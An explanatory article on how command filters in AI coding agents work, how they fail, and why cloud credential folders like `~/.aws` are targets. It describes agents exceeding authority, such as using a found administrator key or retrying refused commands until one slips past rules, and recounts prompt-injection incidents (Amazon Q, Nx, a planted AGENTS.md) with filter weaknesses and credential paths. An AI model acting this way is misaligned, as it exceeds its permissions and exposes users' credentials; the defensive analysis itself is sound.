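# Heuristic detection of dangerous shell commands in AI agents, and the protection of cloud credentials

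## How AI agents run shell commands and what a command filter checks

Heuristic detection of dangerous shell commands is a security technique for AI agents, which are programs that let a language model act on a computer as well as write text. Coding agents do much of their work by running shell commands, which are typed lines, such as `ls` or `git push`, that make the computer list files, send code to a server, delete a folder or start another program. A command filter is a program that inspects each command an agent proposes and decides whether it may run. The filter is heuristic because it relies on signs in the command, such as a program's name, an option or a file path, and cannot prove what the command will do.

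One of those signs is the path of a cloud credential directory, a folder in the user's home directory (such as `~/.aws`) where a cloud provider's tools keep keys or tokens. A command that reads this folder damages nothing on the machine, so a filter that checks only for destructive commands will miss it.

*One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026), a study of the rules that users write for command filters, names three well-known AI agents: Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, and the open-source OpenCode. In all three, a language model chooses what to do, and tools, including one that runs shell commands, do it. A surrounding program, the harness, carries requests and results between the model and the tools.

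### One command, from request to effect

A language model cannot run a command by itself. At OpenAI, the model proposes a command, and a separate program runs it and sends back the output (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, *From model to agent*, 2026).

Suppose a user types "fix the failing tests", the worked example in Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The harness adds its standing instructions and a description of the available tools to the request, and sends the whole text, called the prompt, to the model. The model replies by proposing to run `npm test`, the usual command for starting a JavaScript project's tests. The proposal is structured data. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows one from Codex that contains the name of the tool (`shell`), the command (`cat README.md`, which displays a text file) and the folder to run it in.

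The filter then checks the proposed command. In Manual mode, where Claude Code leaves decisions to the user, the program displays `npm test`, and the user can run it once, run it and approve similar commands for the future, hand further decisions to an automatic reviewer, or refuse. If the user agrees, the harness passes the line to the shell, which starts npm, and npm starts whatever test program the project's files specify. That program can write files, open network connections and start other programs, so the command may do much more to the machine than the displayed text shows.

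The harness then adds the output to the prompt, and the model proposes another step, such as opening a source file, editing it, or running the tests again. The loop ends when the model replies to the user without proposing another tool call. Bolin says an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before then. The filter has to judge each shell command among them separately.

The filter is part of the harness and works independently of the model's judgement. Anthropic explains in its guide to permissions that Claude Code enforces the rules, not the model. If a user writes "never push to the server" in the prompt, the model is less likely to try it, but only a rule in the harness can block the command.

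### The agent has its user's rights

On Linux, each file has an owner and a set of permissions, and each running program (a process) carries the number of a user account. The kernel, the core of the operating system, compares the two whenever a process tries to open a file. According to *credentials(7)*, a Linux manual page, a process started by another process receives copies of its parent's user and group numbers. When the user's terminal starts an agent, the agent starts a shell, and the shell starts a command, they all carry the same account number, so the kernel makes the same comparison whether a person or a model chose the command.

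Anthropic tells Claude Code users, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." This can include reading secrets. According to Anthropic's security documentation, Claude Code on Linux stores its own keys and tokens in a file with mode 0600, which lets the owner read and change the file and blocks other ordinary accounts. The setting doesn't block a process running under the owner's account, such as a shell command Claude runs as that user, because the kernel gives that process the owner's permissions.

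Agents also set their own boundaries, but these can be weaker than they look. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before its file tools access anything outside the folder where it was started. This boundary is only an on-screen prompt, and according to Anthropic, a shell command the user has approved can still write anywhere the user's account can.

Ordinary permissions separate users from one another but not from their own agents. Lecture slides from UT Austin divide the remaining work into limiting what the agent can touch and deciding when it must ask for permission. A sandbox limits what the agent can touch through restrictions that the operating system imposes on a process, whatever command started it. A command filter decides when the agent must ask. It checks the command inside the agent program before the tool runs, as the University of Vermont's *Claude Code permissions sandboxing*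 notes of Claude Code.

### What the shell does to a command before running it

The shell makes commands hard to filter because it can change their text before executing them. The GNU Project's *What is a shell?*, a page of the manual for the Bash shell, defines a shell as a macro processor that executes commands. A macro processor expands short pieces of text into longer ones. The GNU Project's *Shell Operation* describes the order of steps in Bash, which reads the line, splits it into words and operators, groups these into commands, expands them, sets up any redirection of input and output to files, and then executes the result.

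Shell expansion is the step in which the shell rewrites the command. A harmless example is the tilde, which stands for the user's home directory. Suppose Maria's home directory is `/home/maria` and the agent proposes `ls ~/notes` to list her notes. The filter reads the command with the tilde still in it. The shell then replaces the tilde with the value of the `HOME` variable, as described in the GNU Project's *Tilde Expansion*, so `ls` receives `/home/maria/notes`.

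Wildcards can also change the number of words in a command. In a folder that contains `april.txt` and `may.txt`, `ls *.txt` becomes `ls april.txt may.txt`. Bash replaces the pattern with a sorted list of matching filenames and, in its normal configuration, leaves the pattern alone if nothing matches, according to the GNU Project's *Filename Expansion*. The same typed line can therefore become a different command in another folder, or in the same folder after its files change. Tildes and wildcards are two of several kinds of expansion. The GNU Project's *Shell Expansions* gives a fixed order for the others, which include filling in variables, doing arithmetic, inserting the output of one command into another, and finally removing the quotation marks.

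The text a filter reads can therefore differ from what the machine executes. For example, a rule that names `/home/maria/notes` does not match `~/notes`, although both lead to the same folder. A filter can expand such shorthand itself before it compares the command with its rules. This is one part of canonicalization, which means rewriting a command into a standard form without running it. Expanding a tilde is easy, but expanding a wildcard requires the contents of the folder, and expanding a variable requires a value that an earlier part of the same line may have changed.

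A filter can ask the user for approval when it cannot tell from a command's text what the command will do. According to Anthropic, Claude Code asks when it cannot fully parse a command, and always asks when a command is longer than 10,000 characters. It also asks about certain programs when their arguments contain an unquoted wildcard, because the wildcard could expand into an option that makes an otherwise read-only command delete files. These precautions are sensible, but they will also interrupt the user for some harmless commands that are hard to analyze.

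Even if a filter expanded every command perfectly, it could not always determine what the command would do. Chen and Lin define a rule as a test on a command and its arguments that returns either a match or no match, and they stress that the test concerns the command's form. What the command does is determined only when it runs. For example, `npm test` contains nothing for the shell to expand, but the filter still cannot determine from those two words what the project's test program will do.

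### The three-list model

Most filters sort commands using three lists. In the version Chen and Lin draw from several agents, the filter first checks the denylist of commands that must never run. If nothing there matches, it checks the allowlist of commands that may run without approval. Everything else falls into the ask list and goes to a reviewer, either the user or, in more recent designs, a language model.

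Docker, a company known for software that runs programs in isolated containers, has an agent that follows exactly this order. Using the sample rules in Docker's *Permissions*, we can trace three ordinary commands under the default settings.

- `ls src` lists the files in a folder. No deny rule matches. An allow rule covers commands that begin with `ls`, so the command runs and the user sees no question.
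- `git push origin main` sends the user's code to a shared server. It matches neither a deny rule nor an allow rule. An ask rule covers `git push`, and the agent waits for the user's answer.
- `sudo apt update` refreshes the list of available software on some Linux systems, with administrator's rights. A deny rule covers everything that begins with `sudo`. The filter refuses the command at the first list and returns an error to the agent.

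The last of these is routine maintenance, but the filter blocks it because of its first word. Any rule based on a command's form will sometimes block harmless commands.

The order in which a filter checks its lists affects which commands run without a prompt. Suppose a user allows every command that begins with `git` and adds an ask rule for `git push`. Docker matches the allow rule first, so the push runs without a prompt. Claude Code checks deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, so it prompts the user before the push. Anthropic adds that a narrower rule doesn't get priority over a broader one. A user who moves from one product to the other and keeps the same rules could lose protection without seeing an error message.

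Products also differ in how they handle commands that no rule mentions. Docker's agent labels each one safe, destructive or unknown, and the user chooses a mode that determines which ones run. In "balanced" mode, safe commands run and the others need approval. The "restricted" mode, meant for unattended work, refuses the others outright, and the "autonomous" mode runs them all. Claude Code has a built-in set of read-only commands, including `ls`, `cat` and `grep`, which normally run without a prompt. Read-only commands don't alter files, but they can still expose secrets. For example, `cat` can display a file of access keys. To be prompted before such a command, the user has to add a rule.

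Neither company claims its rules will stop an attacker. Docker says its rules help prevent accidental operations and advises against relying on them as a security boundary for untrusted agents. Anthropic writes that a deny or ask rule covers the form in which Claude usually writes a command, and directs readers who need stronger enforcement to the sandbox.

### Where dangerous commands come from

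How much that caveat matters depends on why the agent proposed the command. There are three main reasons, each with an invented example here.

The agent may make a mistake. For example, Maria asks it to delete old build files, and it deletes the source folder next to them. Nobody has tried to disguise the command, so it will probably appear in its most common form, the one rule-writers think of first.

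In indirect prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. For example, an agent might upload the user's cloud keys because a downloaded project's README tells AI assistants to do so. This is possible because, in the loop described above, the harness puts the file's text into the same prompt as the user's request. Chen and Lin assume an adversary of this sort who can dictate the agent's commands and has read the filter's rules. The second assumption is fairly realistic, since many projects keep their rules in the same repository as their code.

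An agent may also exceed its authority in order to finish a task. For example, Maria asks an agent to publish a website, but her account lacks the necessary permission, so the agent uses an administrator's key it finds in her home directory. No attacker is involved, and in a narrow sense there is no error, because the command does what the agent intended. This case is hard for a filter because the agent works in a loop. When the filter refuses a command, the model receives the refusal as output and can propose another way to reach the same goal. An agent that keeps trying may, without intending to hide anything, arrive at a form of the command that no rule covers.

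The same filter can therefore do well against mistakes and badly against injected instructions, so a single score for "dangerous commands" means little unless the testers say whether the commands came from mistakes or injected instructions.

### How to measure a filter

Suppose an agent proposes 100 commands, 10 of them dangerous, and a filter produces the results below. The numbers are made up to illustrate the arithmetic.

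| | Filter stops it | Filter lets it run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of dangerous commands that the filter stops (8 of 10, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless commands that it stops (9 of 90, or 10%). Precision is the share of stopped commands that were dangerous (8 of 17, or about 47%). Slightly more than half of this filter's alarms are therefore false, even though it allows 90% of harmless commands.

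F1 combines precision and detection rate into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

The F1 score here is about 0.59, on a scale from 0 to 1. A filter that stopped all 100 commands would have a perfect detection rate, but a precision of 10% and an F1 score of about 0.18. Plain accuracy is a poor guide when most commands are harmless, because a filter that stopped nothing would classify 90 of the 100 commands correctly while catching no dangerous ones.

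F1 gives missed dangerous commands and false alarms equal weight, even though a missed command may lead to a stolen key while a false alarm may delay the user by a few seconds.

The ask list also complicates the count, because a command waiting for a reviewer has been neither refused nor run. If the filter in the table refused four of the nine harmless commands it flagged and asked the user about the other five, which the user approved, the false-positive rate is 10% when requests for approval count as stops and about 4% when only refusals do.

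## Why cloud credential directories are a realistic target

The harm a missed command can do depends on what it can reach. On a developer's computer, that reach often extends well beyond the machine, because cloud tools store the keys to remote servers, databases and storage in the user's home directory. Someone who copies such a key may be able to delete a company's data or run up its bill without accessing the developer's computer again.

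A cloud provider has to know who is sending each request, but few developers would want to type a password every time. The provider's command-line tool therefore stores a credential, which is data the provider accepts as proof of identity, and uses it for each request.

### What the tools store, and for how long

A long-lived key works until someone cancels it, while a temporary access token expires, often within an hour. But the tool usually stores a refresh token with the access token. The refresh token lets the tool get new access tokens without asking the user to sign in again, so it is often more valuable to a thief than the access token.

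The table shows the default credential locations on Linux and macOS. It is based on documentation from AWS (Amazon Web Services), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, and on Kubernetes' *Organizing Cluster Access Using kubeconfig Files*. Kubernetes runs programs across groups of servers, and its command-line tool has its own credential file.

| Credential | Default location | Form | How long it works |
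|---|---|---|---|
| AWS long-term key | `~/.aws/credentials` | Plain text | Until someone revokes it |
| AWS browser login | `~/.aws/login/cache` | JSON file | 15 minutes, renewable for up to 12 hours |
| Google Cloud user login for programs | `~/.config/gcloud/application_default_credentials.json` | Plain text | Until the session ends, 16 hours by default for new customers |
| Google Cloud service account key | gcloud's configuration folder, or wherever the user saved it | JSON file | Until someone disables or deletes it |
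| Azure login | `~/.azure` | Plain text (encrypted on Windows) | Short access tokens, renewed with a refresh token |
| Kubernetes user entry | `~/.kube/config` | Plain text | No fixed limit; depends on the credential |

An AWS long-term key is stored as two lines in the `credentials` file, an access key ID and a secret access key, which are like a username and password. AWS's *Secure access keys* explains that IDs beginning with `AKIA` belong to long-term keys and IDs beginning with `ASIA` to temporary ones. Temporary credentials also include a session token, which indicates when they expire.

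AWS advises developers not to use long-term keys with real data. If a company's staff sign in through IAM Identity Center, AWS's single sign-on service, the AWS CLI caches a sign-in token in `~/.aws/sso/cache` and doesn't use the `credentials` file. When a developer assumes a role (a set of permissions), the CLI caches the role's temporary credentials in `~/.aws/cli/cache`. In November 2025, AWS (2025) introduced `aws login`, which lets developers sign in through a browser without creating a long-term key. According to AWS's *Login credentials provider*, the CLI saves the resulting short-term credentials and the refresh token together in one file. These methods all shorten the life of the secret but still store it under `~/.aws`, where a filter that protects only the `credentials` file will miss it.

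Google Cloud's command-line tool, `gcloud`, has one set of credentials for its own use and another, called Application Default Credentials, for programs the developer writes. According to Google Cloud, access tokens generated from the Application Default Credentials file cover all of Google Cloud by default, although the user's own permissions still limit what the tokens can be used for. Each access token lasts 60 minutes, or up to 12 hours if an administrator extends it. The refresh token, which is used to get new access tokens, can last much longer. Companies that set up their Google Cloud organization before 2023 may still have a setting that never requires users to sign in again.

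The most dangerous items in Google's folder are the keys to service accounts, which are identities for programs instead of people. Google Cloud says such a key on a developer's machine has no session limit, does not expire automatically and is not subject to 2-Step Verification, the extra check when people sign in.

The Azure CLI stores two kinds of secrets, tokens for people and entries for service principals, which are Azure's identities for programs. According to Microsoft's *Authenticate to Azure using Azure CLI*, access tokens are valid for only a short time, and each comes with a refresh token. Microsoft encrypts both kinds of secrets on Windows and neither on Linux or macOS. Encryption is possible on those systems too. Microsoft's *TOKEN_CACHING.md* describes a library for application developers that can keep its tokens in the encrypted stores built into Linux, macOS and Windows, although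 developers have to switch this on and can let it fall back to plain text.

The Kubernetes file, `~/.kube/config`, lists clusters (groups of servers), users, and pairings of the two. Red Hat describes a user in this file as a credential for the Kubernetes interface, which may be a token, a password or a certificate. In Red Hat's sample, the user entry gives only the path of a certificate stored elsewhere in the home directory, so copying the config file alone would not be enough to get in. Kubernetes also warns that a maliciously written config file can run code or expose other files, which is a reason for a filter to check for changes to this path as well as reads.

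### The argument for the threat

The case for protecting these folders rests on four claims:

1. The files are in standard places, so an attacker can name them without knowing anything about the machine.
2. Many of them are plain text, so whoever can open them can use them.
3. An agent's commands run with the user's rights, so file permissions do not keep the agent out.
4. The credentials work from other machines, so an attacker needs to read them only once.

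If all four are true, a stranger can gain access to a company's cloud through one short command that reads a file and any later step that sends its contents out.

Attackers were looking for credential files long before coding agents existed. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques, lists searching for such files as T1552.001, "Credentials In Files". Google Cloud says that malware often targets `~/.config/gcloud`. *Cloud Threats Retrospective 2026*, from the cloud security company Wiz, reports that exposed secrets were among the most common ways into cloud systems in the publicly documented incidents of 2025. That category covers secrets exposed anywhere, including in public code, so it doesn't measure thefts from home directories. A coding agent adds to the risk because it runs shell commands all day on the machine where the credentials are stored and may follow instructions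 it finds in a text file.

The claim about standard places is the strongest of the four. The locations are standard on purpose. Google's libraries look in the default location automatically, and AWS recommends its `credentials` file so that developers won't put keys in their program code. AWS's and Kubernetes' tools let a user move the files by setting an environment variable, a named value that programs receive when they start. Moving a file would defeat both an attacker who tries only the default path and a filter that protects only that path. Some developers store keys directly in environment variables, which leaves no file to protect.

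Credential files are usually readable, but this depends on the system. Azure's tool encrypts its file on Windows, and a Kubernetes file may contain only a pointer to the secret. Encryption mainly protects against someone who copies the file to another computer. It helps much less against a program running under the user's own account, because the cloud tool runs under the same account and must be able to use the secret. Microsoft describes how other programs can start Azure's tool and obtain an access token for the signed-in user, and Google's tool has a similar function. Both functions have legitimate uses, and a command that calls them contains no file path for a filter to recognize.

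The claim about the user's rights holds for any agent that runs directly under the user's account, but not for one that runs in a sandbox that hides the folder or under a separate account with no cloud credentials. The claim is weaker if the agent has its own limits, though these stop only some attempts, as the Nx case below shows.

Cloud credentials work from any computer by default, but companies can restrict them. AWS writes that anyone who has a user's access keys has the same level of access as the user. Google explains that a thief can copy tokens to another machine and keep using them after the owner has cleaned the infected one. The thief doesn't need the user's second authentication factor, because the user supplied it before Google issued the tokens, and the logs show the thief's activity under the user's name. On AWS, an administrator can restrict keys to certain networks. Google's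 VPC Service Controls blocks requests from outside a company's perimeter, and its Chrome Enterprise Premium can reject requests from computers that lack an approved IP address or certificate. These restrictions don't help if an agent misuses the credential on the developer's own computer, because the request then comes from the expected location.

Expiry also limits the damage, but how much depends on what the attacker copied. Suppose Maria runs `aws login` at 9:00 and an attacker copies her short-term credentials at 14:00. They stop working by 14:15. If the attacker also copied the refresh token from the same file, they may be able to renew the credentials until 21:00. A long-term key copied at the same time would still work a year later unless somebody revoked it. This is the main argument for replacing long-term keys, which is an alternative to relying on command filters.

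Finally, a stolen credential lets an attacker do only what its owner is allowed to do, at least at first. If Maria's key can only read one folder of test data, the attacker can only read that folder. This limits the damage only when permissions are narrow, and many developers need broader ones because their work includes creating servers and changing programs.

### Cases from July 2025 to October 2026

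Four cases connect AI coding tools with credentials on developers' machines. Attackers completed a theft in only one of them, and even there the AI tools did a small part of the work.

On July 13, 2025, someone used a pull request to put a malicious prompt into the VS Code extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. The prompt, reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Hacker injects malicious, potentially disk-wiping prompt into Amazon's AI coding assistant*, told the agent to delete the user's files, then find the user's AWS profiles and use them to delete servers, stored data and user accounts in the cloud. AWS appears to have removed the prompt on July 18, five days before 404 Media reported it. The extension containing the prompt reportedly did not work, and AWS said that no customer resources were affected.

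The aim here was destruction, so the agent did not need to read a key or send one anywhere. AWS's tool loads the credentials itself when a command names a profile. A rule against reading `~/.aws` would therefore not have matched the commands in the prompt, and a filter would have had to recognize the deletions. The prompt also told the agent to skip hidden directories when deleting files. Because `~/.aws` is hidden (its name begins with a dot), this would have preserved the credentials the agent needed for the rest of the task. It is unclear whether the author intended this.

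Nx is a set of tools for building software, with about six million installations a week. On August 26, 2025, attackers used a stolen publishing token to put malicious versions on npm, the public library of JavaScript packages, where they stayed for four hours. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), the project's own account of the attack, describes a script that ran when a developer installed one of these versions. The script searched the machine for sensitive data, tried to use AI tools such as Claude and Gemini, and uploaded the results to public pages on GitHub, the code-hosting site.

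Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* gives the most detailed figures. More than 1,700 users had secrets published, and investigators verified over 2,000 separate secrets. The script took environment variables, GitHub tokens and npm tokens without using AI, and these made up most of the important data. It then used the AI tools for a second search, asking them to list files that might be interesting so that it could upload those too.

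That second search mostly failed. About half of the victims had at least one of the AI tools installed. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests it received, and refusals became more common after the attackers reworded the prompt to describe a penetration test, an authorized attempt to break into a system. Gemini's default restriction to its working folder blocked almost a quarter of its attempts. In many other cases, the tools searched only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files. Overall, Wiz found that AI led to a successful upload in under a quarter of cases. The uploads in its sample contained more than 20,000 files but fewer than 100 valid secrets. Most of those secrets were for AI services and cloud platforms, including AWS and Azure.

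None of the three prompts Wiz published named a cloud credential directory. The first focused on cryptocurrency wallets but also included common names for files that hold secrets, and the later two covered text and configuration files in general. An attacker who listed the default paths of cloud credential directories would presumably have found more cloud credentials.

The Hacker News (2025) reports that StepSecurity, a software security company, called the attack the first known case in which attackers turned developers' AI assistants into tools for this kind of theft. The attack is less useful as evidence about command filters, because the script started the AI tools with options that switch off their requests for approval. A filter that relied on asking the user would have had little chance to act. The script was also already running under the user's account and could have read all of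 these files itself. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* accordingly treats both the Nx and Amazon Q incidents as cases of malicious code that carries prompts for a language model.

Stolen credentials can keep working after the theft is discovered. GitHub took down the published pages, but almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than 24 hours later. The share fell to about 5% only after GitHub began revoking them in bulk. In the meantime, attackers had used leaked tokens to make over 6,700 private code repositories public, and Wiz found thousands of valid credentials in those repositories. Cloud keys that someone has to revoke by hand probably carry the same risk.

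**CVE-2026-12957 (April to June 2026, demonstrated).** This flaw affected Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant that can start helper programs to reach databases and other services. These programs are called MCP servers, after the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. According to The Hacker News (2026), Amazon Q read the list of servers from a file in whatever project was open and started them. An attacker could put a harmful command in that file and wait for a developer to open the project. Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* showed that this could lead to the theft of cloud credentials. SC Media's *Amazon Q Developer extension vulnerability could have exposed cloud credentials* reports that possible lures included fake coding tests for job applicants, and that Wiz told AWS about the flaw on April 20 and AWS released a fix on May 12.

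The accounts differ over how much the developer had to do. Wiz writes that opening the malicious project was enough. AWS's June 23 bulletin, *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), says the user first had to trust the workspace when prompted. Both can be right if the developer agreed to trust the project in general and was never asked about the particular command. Either way, the extension started the command from a settings file without the language model proposing it, so a filter that inspects only the model's proposals would not have checked it.

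**In October 2026, a planted AGENTS.md file led to an attempted attack, and a further theft was demonstrated.** AGENTS.md is a text file in which developers leave instructions for coding agents. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* reports that one was found on the computer of a customer of Forever Security, a security company. The file was written for OpenAI's Codex, disguised as ordinary engineering guidelines, and contained instructions to install a malicious npm package. Forever Security's software stopped the attempt. Nobody knew how the file had got there, but the researchers say a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without the user's approval.

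When the researchers tested the file, Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of attempts. In most of these tests, the code was a harmless substitute that opened a calculator. Codex follows such a file only in a trusted folder, and Downloads becomes one once the user has worked there with Codex. The company says about half of its customers run an agent in Downloads.

The researchers then wrote a different file for Claude Code, which was much harder to fool. In about half of their tests, the agent changed a setting so that it sent its requests and the user's login token to a server the researchers controlled. They used a captured token to take over the account. This supports the claim that a stolen credential works from another machine and shows that instructions in a file can lead an agent to give one away. However, the token was for an Anthropic account, and no one took a cloud key.

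In the four cases, no agent's own shell command read a file in `~/.aws` and sent the contents to an attacker. But criminals have stolen credentials from developers' machines in large numbers, and agents have followed hostile instructions from files. These have happened separately, but it is reasonable to expect attacks that combine them, so a filter for such attacks guards against a likely attack more than a frequent one. All four cases began with an outsider, so they can't be used to estimate how often an agent takes a credential on its own initiative to finish a task.

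### What one exposed key can lead to

An intrusion that Sysdig, a cloud security company, reported in February 2026 shows how much an attacker can do with a single key. The attacker found the key in a public storage bucket, an online folder that the owner had left open to everyone, and not through an agent or in anyone's home directory. The later steps would have been much the same wherever the key came from.

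The key belonged to a user with limited permissions, but according to HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time*, that user had significant access to Lambda, an AWS service that runs small programs on request. The attacker inserted code into one of the victim's existing Lambda programs, and the code created administrator keys for another user account. The attacker went from first entry to full control in less than ten minutes, then moved through 19 AWS identities and began using the victim's paid access to AI models.

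Sysdig concluded that the attacker had used language models for much of the attack. One clue was that the attacker tried to access accounts using numbers a model might invent, which either didn't exist or were just digits in ascending or descending order. AWS replied that its services had worked as designed and that the cause was a misconfigured storage bucket.

The intrusion weakens two earlier reassurances. Narrow permissions protect a company only if they don't include permission to change a program that has wider ones. Ten minutes is also less than the 15-minute life of an `aws login` credential, so an attacker who acted at once could in principle have used a temporary credential with the same permissions to create the administrator keys, which would have kept working after it expired. Short lifetimes still help because few thieves will be that quick every time, especially when a stolen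 token sits unused for an hour.

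## The case for matching known dangerous patterns

The simplest command filter compares a command's text with a short list of forbidden patterns and blocks any match, without trying to work out what the command will do. Companies that ship such lists don't claim they are complete, and they give modest reasons for using them. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that shell commands are not all equally safe, so Codex lets common harmless ones run without approval and can block specific dangerous ones or ask for approval first.

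A short list of dangerous patterns is worth having if it covers a good share of real accidents without interrupting ordinary work too often. That depends partly on how precise the rules can be.

### Four kinds of rule

An exact rule matches only one command. In Claude Code, where `Bash` is the tool that runs shell commands, the rule `Bash(npm test)` matches `npm test` but not `npm test` with an extra option. Exact rules work well in an allowlist because nothing unexpected can follow the approved words, but they work poorly in a denylist because a dangerous command rarely appears twice in the same form.

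OpenAI's *Rules*, the guide to Codex's rule system, describes prefix rules, which match any command that starts with a given list of words. A rule for `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed code change on GitHub, also matches `gh pr view 7888`. The rule doesn't match a command with an option between `pr` and `view`.

A wildcard rule can leave any part of a command unspecified, because `*` matches any text. According to Anthropic, `Bash(ls *)` covers only `ls`, while `Bash(ls*)` also covers the separate program `lsof`. A wildcard in the middle of a rule is riskier. In May 2026, a sample configuration from Anthropic allowed `Bash(git * main)`. The `*` in that rule matches any git subcommand and any option before it, including one that makes git start another program, so the rule allows more than the work on the main branch that it appears to allow. By November, Claude Code showed a startup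 warning about allow rules of this form.

A regular expression is a text pattern that can include alternatives, repetitions and optional characters. Regular expressions are the most flexible of the four and the easiest to misread. Claude Code users can apply one through a hook, a program they supply that receives each command before it runs and can refuse it. yurukusa's *Prevent Claude Code rm -rf Disasters* offers a hook that looks for `rm`, then an option for recursive deletion, then a path that starts with `/`, `~`, `$HOME` or `..`. Its error message describes the target as the root or home directory, but the hook also blocks `rm -rf /home/maria/project/build`, because every absolute path starts with `/`.

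### Which rule wins

Several rules often match the same command. For example, a company might block `aws *`, and a developer might add a rule that allows `aws s3 ls`, which lists cloud storage.

Claude Code refuses the command because it checks deny rules first. Codex also refuses it, because it collects every matching rule and applies the strictest. OpenCode applies the last matching rule, so the command runs only if the developer's rule comes after the company's.

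OpenCode's method makes exceptions easy to write, with the broad rule first and the exceptions below it. But one broad allow rule near the end cancels every refusal above it. OpenCode therefore has a separate layer, called policies, which can only refuse and is checked after the rules. Its documentation gives the example of a policy that refuses `sudo`, and an organization can impose such a policy on all its projects.

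Applying the strictest rule seems better for a short list of actions that must never happen, because a carelessly added rule can't weaken the protection. But a developer who needs `aws s3 ls` then has to persuade the company to replace its one broad rule with several narrow ones.

### What the usual rules look for

Recursive deletion removes a folder and everything inside it. The usual sign is `rm` with the options `-r` (recursive) and `-f` (no confirmation prompts). Developers use the same command every day to clear out downloaded libraries, so a good rule also considers the target. Claude Code has a built-in check for `rm` and `rmdir` commands that target what Anthropic calls critical paths, which include the root of the file system, the home directory, and the working directory and its parents. No allow rule can approve a deletion that this check recognizes. The check also stops some commands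 that don't contain `rm`, when the shell might read the line differently than Claude Code does.

Rules against downloading and running a script match commands that send the output of a program such as `curl` or `wget` straight to a shell. These commands are dangerous because the machine runs code nobody has read. The rules also match the official installation instructions of many respectable tools.

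The usual sign of raised privileges is `sudo`, which lets a command change files that belong to other users or to the system. A rule that blocks `sudo` is easy to write and hard to misunderstand, but it also stops a developer's agent from restarting a local database.

Startup files, such as `.bashrc` and `.zshrc`, contain commands that the shell runs whenever it starts. A line added to one of them can therefore run later in an ordinary terminal, where no filter checks it. Anthropic lists these files as protected paths, along with configuration files for git, npm and other tools that can start programs. An allow rule in a settings file can't approve writes to these paths in advance. The typical false alarm is an installer that adds a new program to the shell's search path.

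A rule can detect an agent reading secrets by looking for paths that may contain them, such as `.env` (a project file that often contains passwords) or `~/.aws`. By default, OpenCode requires approval before its file tool reads a `.env` file but not before it reads `.env.example`, which normally contains only placeholders. A rule for the whole `~/.aws` folder would catch an agent that is only checking which region Maria's servers are in.

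Sending data out is the hardest of these to describe in a pattern, because the same programs download and upload. A developer testing a web service may send data to a server on their own machine with the same options a thief would use. Anthropic says rules that try to restrict a command's arguments are fragile. It gives the example of `curl`, where the address can appear in several positions and forms. It suggests blocking network programs and letting the agent fetch pages through a separate tool with a list of permitted sites, backed by network limits in the sandbox.

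### Five rules and eight commands

The following list of rules is invented. The filter compares each rule with the whole line as typed and applies the strictest match, or lets the line run if no rule matches.

1. Refuse `sudo *`.
2. Ask about `rm -rf *`.
3. Refuse `curl * | bash*`.
4. Ask about `*.bashrc*`.
5. Refuse `*~/.aws*`.

Here is what happens when Maria's agent proposes eight ordinary commands.

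- `ls src` lists a folder. No rule matches, so it runs.
- `rm -rf build` deletes generated files that the next build will recreate. Rule 2 matches, and Maria has to approve a routine cleanup.
- `sudo apt install jq` installs a common program for reading data files. Rule 1 refuses it, and Maria has to install it herself.
- `curl https://example.com/install.sh | bash` downloads an installer and runs it at once. Rule 3 refuses it. Whether the refusal is right depends on the script, which the filter never sees.
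- `grep PATH ~/.bashrc` searches a startup file for one setting. Rule 4 can't distinguish reading from writing, so the filter asks.
- `cat ~/.aws/credentials` would put Maria's AWS keys into the model's prompt. Rule 5 refuses it, as intended.
- `git commit -m "Explain ~/.aws setup"` saves a change to some documentation. The path appears only in the description of the change, but rule 5 refuses the command anyway.
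- `aws s3 ls` lists Maria's cloud storage. AWS's tool uses her keys, but the command doesn't name `~/.aws`, so no rule matches and it runs. The listing is harmless. A command to delete the storage would also have run.

The filter stops six of the eight commands, and only the `cat` command is clearly dangerous. Real work contains far more commands like `ls src`, so this proportion doesn't show how often the filter would interrupt Maria. The false alarms occur because each rule is broader than the harm it is meant to prevent. Maria could narrow rule 2 to the home directory, rule 4 to commands that write, and rule 5 to programs that display files. Each change would remove a false alarm but also let some dangerous command through.

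### How products handle lines with several commands

Claude Code splits a line wherever the shell would start a new command, because comparing a rule with the whole line could miss a forbidden command that follows a permitted one. Anthropic explains that every part must be permitted before the line can run without asking the user, while one forbidden part is enough to block it, even inside a loop or another nested structure. Claude Code also removes certain wrappers before it compares, such as `timeout`, which stops another program after a set time. Because of this splitting, Rule 3 above, which needs both sides of the `|` sign, would probably have to be a hook in Claude Code, since a hook receives the full line.

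Codex is more cautious about splitting a line into commands. It does so only if the line consists of plain words joined by simple operators. If the line contains wildcards, variables or redirection, Codex compares the whole script with its rules as a single item. This prevents a rule that allows one program from accidentally approving the rest of the line. However, a rule that forbids a program also won't match it inside such a line, so other settings determine what happens.

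A rule can also fail because of how a product starts the shell. In *Codex CLI 0.119.0 on Windows*, xoofee (2026) describes an allow rule for common git commands that never matched. Two versions that accounted for PowerShell, the Windows shell through which Codex ran the commands, didn't match either, and only a rule with the exact full command worked. This is one user's test of one version, and OpenAI describes the rules as experimental. Users can notice a broken allow rule because the agent keeps asking for permission, but they get no warning that a deny rule is broken until a command it should have blocked runs.

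### Whether a rule against reading a file covers shell commands

Many agents have a built-in tool for reading files and can also read them through the shell. A user who forbids reading `~/.aws` probably wants to block both. The table shows what each control covers, according to the documentation of Claude Code and OpenCode. The sandbox row comes from the University of Vermont.

| Control | Agent's own file tool | Shell command that names the file | Program that opens the file itself |
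|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code `Read` deny rule | Yes | Yes, for commands it recognizes | No |
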